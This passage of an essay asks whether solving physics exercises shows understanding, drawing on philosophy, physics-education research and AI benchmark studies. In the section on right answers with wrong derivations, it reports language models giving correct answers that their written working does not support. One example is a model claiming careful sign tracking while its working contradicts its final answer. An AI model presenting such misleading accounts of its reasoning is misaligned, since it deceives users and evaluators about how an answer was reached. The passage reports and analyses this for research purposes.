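The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test takes about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, which takes only a logically possible counterexample. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must manage without such a vast search, they have accepted his point that how a system produces its answers matters.

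Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts Block's logic but thinks it makes no practical difference. Physicists' estimates suggest the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and Shieber allows 10²⁰⁰. A table of all possible conversations doubles with every extra bit of conversation, so even a store of that size could cover only about 670 bits. English carries roughly five bits per word, so the machine would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowers the limit to about 27 seconds by accounting for the time signals would need to cross the store.

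Shieber's calculation supports the Turing Test because there are too many possible conversations for a machine to store every reply. It gives much less support to an exam of familiar exercises, because their answers can fit in a small table of the kind Block described, like the answers at the back of a textbook.

### What compression shows

For exercises, the argument from size has to start with the number of versions that a single template allows. Take a rod of mass M and length d, hinged at one end, with a small weight of mass m fixed to it at a distance x from the hinge. Someone releases it from rest at an angle θ₀, in a place where the acceleration due to gravity is g, and the student has to find how fast it is turning at the lowest point. Setting the energy lost in the fall equal to the energy of rotation gives

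ω² = 2g(1 − cos θ₀)(Md/2 + mx)/(Md²/3 + mx²).

The exercise has six quantities. If each can take 100 values, there are 100⁶, or 10¹², versions. At four bytes per answer, a table of all the answers would take up four terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk. But a language model could hardly have learned the table from its training text. If each version and its solution took up 100 tokens, the whole set would be about 17 times as long as the text Olmo 3 was trained on in its first stage. A model that correctly answers versions chosen at random must therefore be working most of them out from something much shorter than the list of answers, and in that sense it has compressed them.

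This rules out recall as the explanation for most of the answers, but not surface matching. The formula above gives all 10¹² answers, and a solver could learn to use it whenever the words "rod", "hinge" and "weight" occur together. Such a solver would still use it if the hinge were a quarter of the way along the rod, where the formula is wrong. Changing only the numbers is the easiest way to make a new exercise from an old one, but it will never reveal this mistake.

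An examiner can learn more by changing the set-up of the problem. If each of 20 features, such as a second weight, a spring or friction at the hinge, can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, kinds of problem. A solver with a separate formula for each kind would need a million formulas and a way of telling from the wording which one to use. A solver that works out what each part contributes to the energy or the torque needs only a principle and about 20 rules. If a system does well on a random selection of these problems, it is much more likely to be using the second method. Even so, it may have learned rules that cover those 20 features and nothing else in mechanics.

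Block would not accept that a compact method is enough for intelligence either. He imagines a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It needs no enormous table because it solves the same equations each time. Block still thinks that a computer copying a philosopher this way is calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy.

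### Understanding as what one can do

The classic statement of the opposing view is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). As Block reports, Ryle held that having a disposition does not mean being in a particular state. On this view, calling a glass brittle just means that it breaks easily, not that it has some hidden property that causes the breaking. Likewise, saying that a student understands mechanics means saying what the student can do with it, over a range of problems that includes many the student will never meet.

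Ryle did not think one success was enough. When a drunk at a chessboard makes a brilliant move, the spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves are nonsense, if he would be unlikely to repeat it, and if he could not say why he made it. They decide this by considering what else he does and could do, without looking for an event in his head.

Daniel Dennett defended the Turing Test in a similar spirit in 1985. He thought open conversation draws on so many abilities that anything able to keep it up could also do many other intelligent things. He called the test a "philosophical conversation stopper", but Shieber notes that it did not end the debate as hoped.

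Ryle's view has trouble with Block's machine as an account of what "understanding" means, because the machine can do everything required for an hour. The view works better as a guide to judging real systems, since a machine that large cannot exist. Any real system that can handle an open-ended range of problems must contain some compact organisation that explains how it does so. Ryle would apply the word "understanding" to the performances and Van Camp to whatever produces them, but over a wide enough range of problems they would usually pick out the same systems.

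In practice nobody sees the whole range, so Shieber calculates how well a sample can stand in for it. Suppose a solver counts as capable if it would answer at least half of all possible questions sensibly. An incapable solver then has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of sensibly answering more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The calculation is sound, but the questions must be drawn at random from the whole range. Nobody can do that for all the situations to which Newtonian mechanics applies, and textbook authors choose situations for their neat solutions. A thousand right answers to textbook exercises therefore do not justify the same confidence.

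### Whether understanding has to be conscious

Much of the Chinese Room's force comes from readers imagining what it would be like to sit in the room. Searle invites this by proposing that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked that way. His stated subject is intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something, but readers can easily conclude that what is missing is an experience.

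The view that understanding requires conscious experience has some merit. The philosopher Galen Strawson asked readers to imagine a French speaker and someone who knows no French listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ because only one of them understands. The example shows that understanding often comes with an experience, but not that understanding consists of one. A physicist in a dreamless sleep still understands mechanics, and de Regt treats the feeling of understanding as separate from understanding a theory.

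A defender of the link with consciousness can reply that the physicist could wake up and have the experience, while a computer could not. If the word "understanding" includes that condition, a computer that experiences nothing does not understand mechanics, even if the bridges it designs stand up. People can still find out whether a system uses the theory, and how far its competence extends, without first settling whether it is conscious, because a system with no experience could use recall, surface matching or structural grasp. Testing a system on mechanics problems does not help show whether it is conscious.

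### Three attitudes to language models

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, sort the people now arguing about language models into three camps. Those they call anthropomorphisers, such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, readily apply words like "understanding" to the models. Deflationists, among them Emily Bender, Noam Chomsky and Luciano Floridi, prefer to talk about statistics, correlations and matrix multiplications. Indifferentists think that if a model produces the outputs people want, it does not much matter how. According to Queloz and Beckmann, more people act on this last view than defend it in print.

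Deflationists often argue from how developers train the models. David Leslie, for example, wrote in 2023 that the models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how often the symbols occur together. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, answer that a simple objective can produce complicated ways of achieving it. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The description is also incomplete for current models, which developers train to get right answers as well as to predict text. This answer removes one reason to think that understanding is impossible, but gives no reason to think that a particular model understands anything.

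Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating understanding as all or nothing, so that failing a single task that people can do proves a model has none. They report that some of the disagreement comes from using two kinds of account. Under ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it behaves well enough. Model-based accounts also require suitable internal representations, so a machine can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

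### Does the concept return under another name?

Queloz and Beckmann argue that neither indifference nor deflation works in practice. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case, receives an unexpected diagnosis and has to decide whether to trust it. A mathematical description of the model does not help her, because it is equally true whether the diagnosis is right or absurd. If she calls the model's output pattern-matching, she still has to determine whether the patterns reflect the causes of the disease or the wording of medical reports.

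A model's record is not enough for a user deciding whether to trust its diagnosis of an unusual case. The model can score 95 per cent on a test of diagnosis by using shortcuts that may fail on that case. Its record on similar cases doesn't solve the problem, because which cases are similar depends on the cause of the illness, which the user is trying to find out. The user therefore has to ask how the model reached its answer. This means asking whether the output would change if the relevant facts changed, whether the model's answers about the course of the disease, its complications and its treatment fit together, and whether the model has found a rule that covers many cases. Woodward, Hills, Kvanvig, Kitcher and others proposed these as marks of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a deflationist who uses them is relying on the concept of understanding without calling it that.

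The argument gives users good reason to care how a system reached an answer only when they cannot check the answer themselves. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, for example, users can rely on the theorem however the proof was produced.

A better defence for deflationists is to agree that people must sort trustworthy processes from untrustworthy ones, but deny that this requires the concept of understanding. In the 1870s Lord Kelvin designed a machine that predicted tides by using wheels and pulleys to add up the regular effects of the Moon and the Sun. It followed the real structure of the tides, could make predictions for future years, and could be reset for another port. A harbour master had good reason to trust it more than a copy of last year's tide table, and good reason not to trust it about storm surges. These are judgements about which process to trust, and the harbour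 master could make them without saying that the machine understood the tides.

This defence recovers a useful technical notion of understanding, but one that lacks much of what people ordinarily infer from the word. For example, people expect someone who understands a method to be able to explain how they used it. Queloz and Beckmann drop this expectation for language models because they find that a model's answers come from many parallel mechanisms. A deflationist can reasonably ask why anyone should keep the word if it encourages mistaken inferences. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) make a related complaint in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. After analysing hundreds of thousands of research articles, they argue that human-like terms are often useful but carry assumptions that may hold research back, such as that models have to reason in ordinary language.

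Queloz and Beckmann could answer that Kelvin knew what his machine could do because he had designed it, whereas nobody designed a language model's methods one by one. This difference explains why people use mental vocabulary when they investigate a model, but it doesn't show that they have to. The argument shows that users need a distinction like the one between structural grasp and surface matching, and a deflationist can draw that distinction without using the word "understanding".

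### When a failure misleads

Besides giving right answers for the wrong reasons, a system can give wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with a lack of ability, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. A nervous student, for example, may fail an exam on a subject she knows. Researchers allow for this with people, but Millière and Rathkopf find that they rarely do so with language models. Millière and Rathkopf define anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without justifying those standards, and they describe two forms of it.

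A failure does not always show a lack of competence. An early comparison found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, and they did as well as people or better. A model may also fail on a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps.

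Millière and Rathkopf call the other form mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a method because people do not use it. They contrast a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general procedure for addition unlike the one people use. They deny that the first model is competent, because its table fails on new sums, but they see no reason to deny that the second is. Their view is close to Block's view of the toaster and the Martians.

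Humans are the only undisputed example of a creature that thinks with language, so there is no other standard to compare AI systems against. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. If an ability is defined as requiring neurons, no computer can have it, and there is nothing left to investigate.

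The charge of bias is easy to overuse. If every failure has an excuse, no result can count against a model. In discussing tests of grammar, Millière and Rathkopf suggest accepting an excuse only if the difficulty lowers performance and is independent of the ability being tested. Suppose a model sets up the equation for the hinged rod correctly but makes a mistake taking a square root. Taking square roots is not part of mechanics, so if the model gets 1.64 seconds once it has a calculator, the mistake is little evidence against its grasp of the theory. If it treats all the rod's mass as if it were at the far end, a calculator will not help, and the failure can't be excused this way, because understanding that the position of the mass matters is part of the theory.

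## Students who solve the problems and miss the concepts

Teachers knew long before language models existed that students can give correct answers without understanding them. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973), by the mathematics educator Stanley Erlwanger, describes a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny's school used a programme in which children worked through booklets alone, checked their answers against a key, and moved on once they scored 80 per cent on a test. He progressed faster than average.

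When Erlwanger talked to Benny, he found that Benny used his own rules. To write a fraction as a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. He accepted that this rule made 4/11 and 11/4 both equal 1.5. To add 0.3 and 0.4, he added 3 and 4, counted two decimal places and wrote 0.07. Counting places this way is correct for multiplication, and Benny multiplied decimals correctly, so a page of multiplications would not have revealed the problem. When his answer didn't match the key, he assumed that the key listed only one of several right answers, and tried others until one matched.

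One boy's case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a child can pass tests for years with wrong rules. More often, pupils have the right rule and don't know why it works. The British psychologist Richard Skemp called this instrumental understanding, or "rules without reasons", in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (1976). Relational understanding means knowing both what to do and why. In Skemp's example, a pupil who had learned that area is length times breadth was asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The pupil answered 300 square centimetres, because "area is always in square centimetres". Skemp conceded that instrumental understanding is often quicker to acquire and brings right answers sooner, which helps explain why it is so common in classrooms.

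### A test made of tempting mistakes

Physics teachers have a standard test for this gap, the Force Concept Inventory. Like other concept inventories, it tests basic concepts and offers common misconceptions as wrong answers. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced the test, which was designed to make students choose between Newton's ideas about force and those of common sense. The revised version has 30 questions with five options each. A similar question might read as follows.

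An adult of 90 kilograms skates into a child of 30 kilograms who is standing still on the ice. While they are in contact:

- A. the adult pushes harder on the child
- B. the child pushes harder on the adult
- C. they push equally hard on each other
- D. the adult pushes on the child, who does not push back
- E. neither pushes on the other, and the child is simply in the way

The answer is C, by Newton's third law. If each pushes with 300 newtons, the adult slows at 3.3 metres per second squared, while the child speeds up at 10. The child's acceleration is greater because the child has a third of the mass, but a student can easily conclude that the adult pushed harder and choose A. Hestenes and colleagues matched the wrong options in their test to 28 misconceptions. Option A fits the belief that the heavier body exerts the greater force, D the belief that only active things exert forces, and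 E the belief that obstacles exert no force.

A textbook exercise on the same law might give the adult's push as 300 newtons and ask for the child's. Anyone who remembers that action equals reaction can write down 300.

According to Hestenes and colleagues, most physics professors at first think the questions are too trivial to be informative, and are then shocked by their own students' results. In regular high-school physics classes in Arizona, 612 students averaged 27 per cent before the course and 48 per cent after it. Hestenes and colleagues put the threshold for thinking in Newtonian terms at about 80 per cent, and a regular physics class at Harvard averaged 77. They also interviewed 16 graduate students about buoyancy and judged that only two really understood it. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that differences in pressure cause the upward push.

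### What a course full of problems leaves out

The largest early comparison of teaching methods came from Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, who collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. Most had taken the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor before and after the course. To compare classes that started at different levels, Hake divided each class's average gain by the largest gain it could have made:

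g = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before).

Hestenes and colleagues report two university classes that both finished with an average of 63 per cent, though one had started at 52 and the other at 34. The first gained 11 of a possible 48 points (g = 0.23), and the second gained 29 of a possible 66 (g = 0.44).

Hake counted 14 courses as traditional because they relied mainly on lectures, step-by-step lab work, and exams that students could pass by following set procedures. These courses had an average g of 0.23, and none reached 0.3. In the other 48, students spent much of their time on activities that gave them immediate feedback from classmates or teachers. Those courses averaged 0.48, although seven of them fell below 0.3.

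This was not a controlled experiment. Teachers sent in their own results and described their own methods, which Hake admitted favours outstanding courses. Teachers who try new methods may also be keener. Even so, the traditional courses gave much the same result in high schools, colleges and universities. Hake also suspected that many worse results went unreported because they were embarrassing.

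Hake's survey shows that a course built around routine problems can leave students still missing most of the concepts they lacked at the start, but not that the best problem solvers were the ones who missed the concepts. Classes with higher average scores on the concept test also tended to have higher averages on the Mechanics Baseline, a more quantitative problem-solving test. Across the 30 courses with results for both, the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hake attributes this to the Baseline requiring conceptual understanding as well, unlike most traditional exams. If so, whether solving a problem shows understanding depends more on the kind of problem than on whether it involves numbers.

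The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur reported a more direct comparison in *Peer Instruction* (1997). He gave his students two questions about electric circuits, each marked out of ten. One was a standard calculation with Kirchhoff's laws, the rules for adding up currents and voltages. For the other, they only had to say what would happen to some light bulbs and the current when someone closed a switch. The students averaged 6.9 on the calculation and 4.9 on the light bulb question, which most physics teachers expect to be easier.

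More practice does not necessarily close the gap. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied Korean students who estimated they had each solved 300 to 2,900 physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics, but they still had many of the conceptual difficulties with basic mechanics that earlier researchers had found in beginners. The number of problems they had solved correlated little with how well they understood the concepts.

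The students estimated the counts themselves, and errors in their estimates would weaken any correlation. Every student had solved at least 300 problems, so the result doesn't show that the first few hundred taught them nothing. Kuhn would not have expected the thousandth problem to add much, but he did expect students to have learned what the laws mean by then, and many of these students had not.

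Gerace and Beatty (2005) argue in *Teaching vs. Learning* that students miss the concepts because most traditional problems require them to find one quantity using one principle, usually from the latest lecture. Students therefore concentrate on reaching the number and don't practise analysing the situation.

They illustrate this with a ladder that leans against a smooth wall, with a man standing on one rung. In the traditional version, students receive all the numbers and calculate the friction at the foot of the ladder. Let the ladder have length L and mass m, and make an angle θ with the floor, and let the man have mass M and stand a distance x up the ladder. Balancing the torques about the foot gives a friction force of

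f = (g/tan θ)(m/2 + Mx/L).

For a 10-kilogram ladder at 60 degrees and a 70-kilogram man halfway up, the friction is 226 newtons. A student can get that number by substitution without noticing what the formula implies for someone on the ladder. Gerace and Beatty's other version has no numbers, and students have to say whether the friction increases, decreases or stays the same as the man climbs. It increases, reaching 424 newtons when he is at the top, so a ladder that holds when he is halfway up may still slip as he goes higher. This question is close to de Regt's test of whether someone can see the consequences of a theory without calculating.

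### What beginners attend to

The experiments by Chi and colleagues suggest what students look at when they choose a method. In the sorting experiment, all eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students agreed on pairs that looked quite different but shared a principle. The undergraduates were not sorting carelessly, since they made about as many groups as the doctoral students and produced nearly the same groups when they sorted the problems again. The first time, they took 30 seconds per problem and the doctoral students took 45, perhaps because the doctoral students had to work out more about each problem before placing it.

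In a later task, two undergraduates who had earned an A in mechanics had to describe their basic approach to each of 20 problems. They could not name a principle. They either said something general enough to fit any problem or started writing equations.

One problem concerned a block that falls onto a spring and compresses it. As Chi and colleagues reconstruct one student's reasoning, the falling block suggested F = Mg, the spring suggested F = −kx, and because both equations contained F he set them equal. Leaving aside the sign, that gives a compression of Mg/k, which is how far the spring would sink with the block at rest on it. The height of the fall has dropped out of the answer, so a block dropped from a roof would compress the spring no more than one placed on it gently. The right method uses energy. If the block falls a height h before it touches the spring, the greatest compression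 y satisfies

Mg(h + y) = ½ky².

A 1-kilogram block that falls half a metre onto a spring of stiffness 100 newtons per metre compresses it by 43 centimetres, but the student's method gives 10 centimetres.

Only two students did that sorting task, but other researchers have tried it with larger groups. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reviews several of these attempts. Veldhuis tested 94 introductory students and 20 professors, and could not draw a conclusion from two sets of ordinary textbook-style problems. The expected difference between students and professors appeared only with sets in which he had crossed principles with surface features, and even then the students' behaviour was more complex than sorting by appearance.

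In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh had three introductory classes of more than 100 students each categorize physics problems. The introductory students overlapped somewhat with graduate students and made far fewer groups with superficial names than Chi and colleagues had found, possibly because teachers had changed their courses in response to that original study. When Wolf and colleagues had 18 professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems, most of the variation came from a difference in sorting style unrelated to expertise.

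The sharp division between novices and experts therefore does not hold up well, though beginners rely more on appearances when the problems are designed to separate the two groups. A sorting task is also a poor way to establish that a particular solver is an expert. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) reports that the AI model GPT-5 sorted 60 exam questions in a way that was "not novice-like", but this is weak evidence of expertise because people's results vary so much.

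### Does the inventory measure one thing?

Hestenes and colleagues divided the concept of force into six parts, including each of Newton's three laws, and intended their questions to cover all six. If students learn these parts separately, they should tend to get the questions on each part right or wrong together. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions whose results are correlated.

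Researchers did not find the six groups in students' answers. Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*, report that Huffman and Heller found two groups among 145 high-school students and only one among 750 university students. Scott, Schumayer and Gray later found five among 2,150 students, but one of these explained much of the variation. Stewart and colleagues found nine in their own analysis of 4,716 tests. Some of the nine arose because several questions share a description or repeat the same reasoning. After they removed such questions, six groups remained, but these had little to do with the structure of Newtonian mechanics.

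A model built starting from the steps an expert would use to answer each question fitted the students' answers better than the original six-part scheme did, and it supported a distinction between Newton's first and second laws.

The total score is a reasonable measure of how far someone thinks in Newtonian terms, but a much weaker measure of which concepts they have. According to Stewart and colleagues, Traxler and colleagues also found eight questions substantially biased towards men and two towards women, and proposed a shorter version of 19 questions. Hake thought most physicists would agree that a low score shows a lack of understanding, but noted a dispute over whether a high score shows that a student has a unified concept of force.

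### Mistakes with a pattern

A concept inventory works because people's mistakes are fairly predictable. Random guessing on a test with five options per question averages 20 per cent, but Hake points out that a student with thoroughly non-Newtonian ideas may score lower because the wrong options are attractive. Wang and Bao's analysis of 2,802 college students, described by Stewart and colleagues, supports this. For most questions, the estimated chance that a student of very low ability would answer correctly was below 20 per cent.

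The pattern differs between countries. In *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 in South Africa. On 14 of the 30 questions, they found large differences between students in the two countries who had the same skills according to their statistical model. They attribute this to differences in how the two groups reason about forces. But the model included only three broad skills, such as working with vectors, so students with the same profile could still know different things about forces. Many researchers also doubt that beginners hold consistent wrong theories. They think beginners put together each answer from small pieces of knowledge, and that the pieces they use depend on the question's wording.

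Even a consistent mistake goes unnoticed if the questions are badly chosen. Benny's rule for turning fractions into decimals gives the right answers for 5/5, 9/6 and 32/8, which are 1.0, 1.5 and 4.0. He would get full marks on a test of those three fractions, but he would get 2/10 wrong. Erlwanger found the rule by asking Benny how he got his answers, and Hestenes and colleagues drew on years of research into what students believe. Their knowledge of human mistakes lets a teacher assume that hardly anyone will pass a good short test without understanding the subject. That knowledge may not help much with a language model that makes different mistakes.

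## How AI systems score on textbook exercises

If language models make different mistakes from students, the models' mistakes deserve as much attention as their marks. Marks and mistakes are both available for *Fundamentals of Physics*, a popular university textbook by Halliday and Resnick. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) gave 1,203 of the textbook's end-of-chapter problems to o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They used odd-numbered problems, because the book has answers only for those, and ran the model five times on each.

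o4-mini got about 90 per cent of the problems right, averaged over all attempts. It scored 96 per cent on text-only problems and 79 per cent on problems that also had a picture. Scores varied little between topics, from 87 per cent in optics to 93 per cent in thermodynamics. They fell from 94 per cent on problems the textbook marks as easy to 84 per cent on those it marks as hard.

The model sometimes did much worse on problems with pictures than on text problems. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, it solved every text problem but only 46 per cent of those with pictures. A model can misread a figure even when it can apply the laws of motion correctly, so these failures are weak evidence that it doesn't understand the theory.

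In their 2025 study of an older model, o3-mini, Bralin and Rebello used a stricter standard, counting a problem as solved only if all five attempts gave the right answer. The model solved 384 of 408 text problems, or 94 per cent. Its average score must have been higher, because a problem answered correctly four times out of five adds 0.8 to an average but nothing to this count. The stricter score shows how far a user can rely on the model, but it does not rule out recall, because a model can repeat a stored answer every time.

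Two of the 24 failures show how different a model's mistakes can be. In the first problem, a particle moves counterclockwise round a circle at constant speed. Its acceleration is (6, 4) metres per second squared at one moment and (4, −6) three seconds later, before it has completed a full turn. The two accelerations are at right angles, so the particle has gone either a quarter or three quarters of the way round. Only three quarters fits the counterclockwise direction, which makes the radius 2.92 metres. The model overlooked the direction and considered only the quarter turn, which gives 26.3 metres.

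In the second problem, two neutron stars fall towards each other. The model got as far as the square root of 3.335 × 10¹⁴ but wrote 5.78 × 10⁵ instead of 1.83 × 10⁷. Millière and Rathkopf would excuse this kind of slip.

### Graduate problems

The first scores on graduate problems were much lower. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 520 calculation problems based on 17 textbooks. The problems range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and are mainly about the physics of solids and liquids. In August 2025 the best of the 18 models tested, xAI's Grok 4, got just under 29 per cent right. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to sort the wrong answers by cause, and it most often classified them as misuse of a concept. But two thirds of GPT-4o's own wrong answers fell into that category, so its classifications deserve limited trust.

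Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote or adapted 57 problems at five levels for *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*. In February 2025, o3-mini averaged 97 and 100 per cent on the two undergraduate levels, 87 per cent on easy graduate problems, 57 per cent on harder graduate problems and 15 per cent on research problems.

These figures are now out of date. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. Twelve of the 39 models tested scored above 95 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75 problems. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 57 per cent. Scores on competition problems have also risen. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini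 agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory paper of the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students.

Flaws in the tests also caused some low scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, which found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. It concludes that the published scores substantially understate what the best models can do on well-posed problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives the example of a question about metal fatigue from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Answering it requires a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is just as standard, so a model that picks one million loses the mark however well it reasons. The 29 per cent on CMPhysBench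 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

### How graders decide

The simplest way to score an exercise is to compare the final answer with the answer key. Bralin and Rebello did this by hand for o3-mini. For o4-mini, they had GPT-5 do it, then checked 600 of its decisions and found 14 wrong.

Formulas are harder to compare than numbers. The period of a hinged rod of length d can be written as 2π√(2d/3g) or √(8π²d/3g). An algebra program can confirm that the two are equal, but it may reject an answer that uses a different convention. GPT-6.1-Sol got a perfect score on QFT-Bench, but the algebra program accepted only 68 per cent of its answers. A second model, Claude Opus 5, compared the rest with the reference solutions and accepted them all.

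Opus 5 may be good at grading solutions, but earlier models were not. Chung and colleagues had GPT-4o give whole solutions a letter grade, and nearly a fifth of the solutions it gave an A had a wrong final answer. For their main results, they instead required each answer to be a short computer program, which they ran on several sets of inputs. For the rod, the program would take d and g and return the period, so a formula that happened to work for one length would fail for another.

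Marking answers only right or wrong gives a formula that is missing a factor of two the same score as nonsense. To give partial credit, Wang and colleagues turn each formula into a tree of symbols and count the changes needed to turn the model's tree into the correct one. Fewer changes mean a higher score, and Grok 4 scored 36 out of 100. The scores agreed well with experts' ratings (a correlation of 0.90), but they measure how similar the symbols are, which can differ from how similar the physics is. For example, a solver that uses the string formula for the rod writes 2π√(d/g). This lacks only a factor of 2/3 under the root, so it would earn substantial credit, although the solver has treated all the rod's mass as if it were at the free end.

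Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-PHYSICS*, grade the steps instead. They break the reference solution into formulas and record which ones depend on which. For the rod, the formulas might be:

1. I = md²/3 (the moment of inertia)
2. τ = −(mgd/2) sin θ (the torque)
3. θ″ = −(3g/2d) sin θ (from 1 and 2)
4. θ″ = −(3g/2d)θ (from 3, for small angles)
5. T = 2π√(2d/3g) (from 4)

A program looks for these formulas in the model's solution. When it finds one, it also gives credit for every formula that one depends on. The score is

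S = (formulas found, plus all those they depend on) / (all formulas in the reference solution).

A solver that reaches line 3 and then goes wrong scores 3/5. One that uses the string formula throughout matches nothing and scores 0, which is fairer than the score from the symbol count. With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 got 29 per cent of final answers right on this benchmark but earned 54 per cent for steps, so it often had many of the steps right when its final answer was wrong. On a sample of 70 solutions, the method agreed with human experts somewhat better than a model acting as judge did, but still only modestly.

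But a solver that writes down line 5 from memory, with no derivation, scores 5/5. The rule assumes that anyone who has the last formula had the earlier ones. This is reasonable for giving partial credit, but the score doesn't show whether a right answer came from recall or a mistaken argument.

### Right answers with wrong derivations

Suppose a solver wrongly claims that the rod's centre of mass is two thirds of the way down, when it is at the midpoint, and so uses 2d/3 as the length in the string formula. The solver still gets the correct answer, 1.64 seconds, because 2d/3 is the right length for a different reason, the one Huygens found. If the hinge is moved to a quarter of the way down a one-metre rod, the same mistake gives 1.30 seconds, while the true period is 1.53 seconds.

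Liu and colleagues used Opus 5 to search the models' written reasoning on QFT-Bench for correct answers that the derivation did not support. On average, 7.2 per cent of a model's correct answers were unsupported. The rate was roughly 20 to 40 per cent for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge c, a number that characterises a certain kind of quantum theory, as a function of a parameter λ. Its working led to the expression

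λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1).

This is the square of λ − (λ − 1), so it equals 1 for every λ, and the working implies that c is always 2. The model then gave c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which is correct and never exceeds 1. Its answer included claims of careful sign tracking and support from many references, but no correction to the earlier line. The most likely explanation is that the model had memorized the result.

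Familiar results can also spoil a correct derivation, a kind of mistake that surface matching would produce. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, derived the right expression for another problem but then multiplied it by the electric charge e to match the quantity's usual definition. The answer was wrong because the problem had specified a different definition. Chung and colleagues saw something similar on a TPBench problem about supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two types of particle. The problem's sign convention probably differed from the usual one, and every advanced model gave the standard answer without the minus sign that the problem required.

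A model that writes a flawed derivation may have corrected it in reasoning that readers cannot see. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies do not release the full reasoning of their leading models. A sound derivation does not prove that a model grasps the structure of the theory either, since the model may have recalled it. But the low rates for the strongest models make it unlikely that they usually remember only the final result and invent the steps.

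### How much memory could explain

Researchers can detect contamination directly by searching the training data for the test problems, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3. When the data are private, researchers can instead use problems that a model cannot have seen. Chung and colleagues published ten of their problems and kept the rest private. They mostly avoided typing problems into ChatGPT, because OpenAI trains on those conversations, but they admit that they entered some early on.

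The Halliday and Resnick problems and their answers have been in print for years, so models have very probably trained on many of them, and a score of 96 per cent cannot rule out recall. But the mistakes suggest that the models were often calculating. On the neutron star problem, for example, a model got a square root wrong, which it would not have needed to work out if it were simply reciting the answer. The lower scores on problems with pictures also suggest calculation, since a model that recognised a problem from its wording could give a stored answer without reading the figure. This evidence is weaker, because solutions that refer to a figure may also be harder to learn from text.

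TPBench gives better evidence against recall. Its problems do not come from public collections, and about half, including most at the graduate and research levels, were new. The average of 87 per cent on the easy graduate problems therefore cannot come mainly from stored solutions to those exact problems, though it could come from methods learned on similar ones. The fall to 15 per cent on research problems is harder to interpret because harder problems also tend to be more novel. The low score could reflect longer calculations, less help from memory, or both.

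The near-perfect scores on QFT-Bench are less secure in this respect. Liu and colleagues adapted their problems to make the answers hard to look up, but the central charge that Opus 4.6 had to find is a standard textbook result, which a model can learn without ever seeing the question.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

Like contamination, reinforcement learning on problems of the same general type as the tests can raise a score. Companies publish little about the effects of this training, so Woodward and colleagues ran a small experiment to test them.

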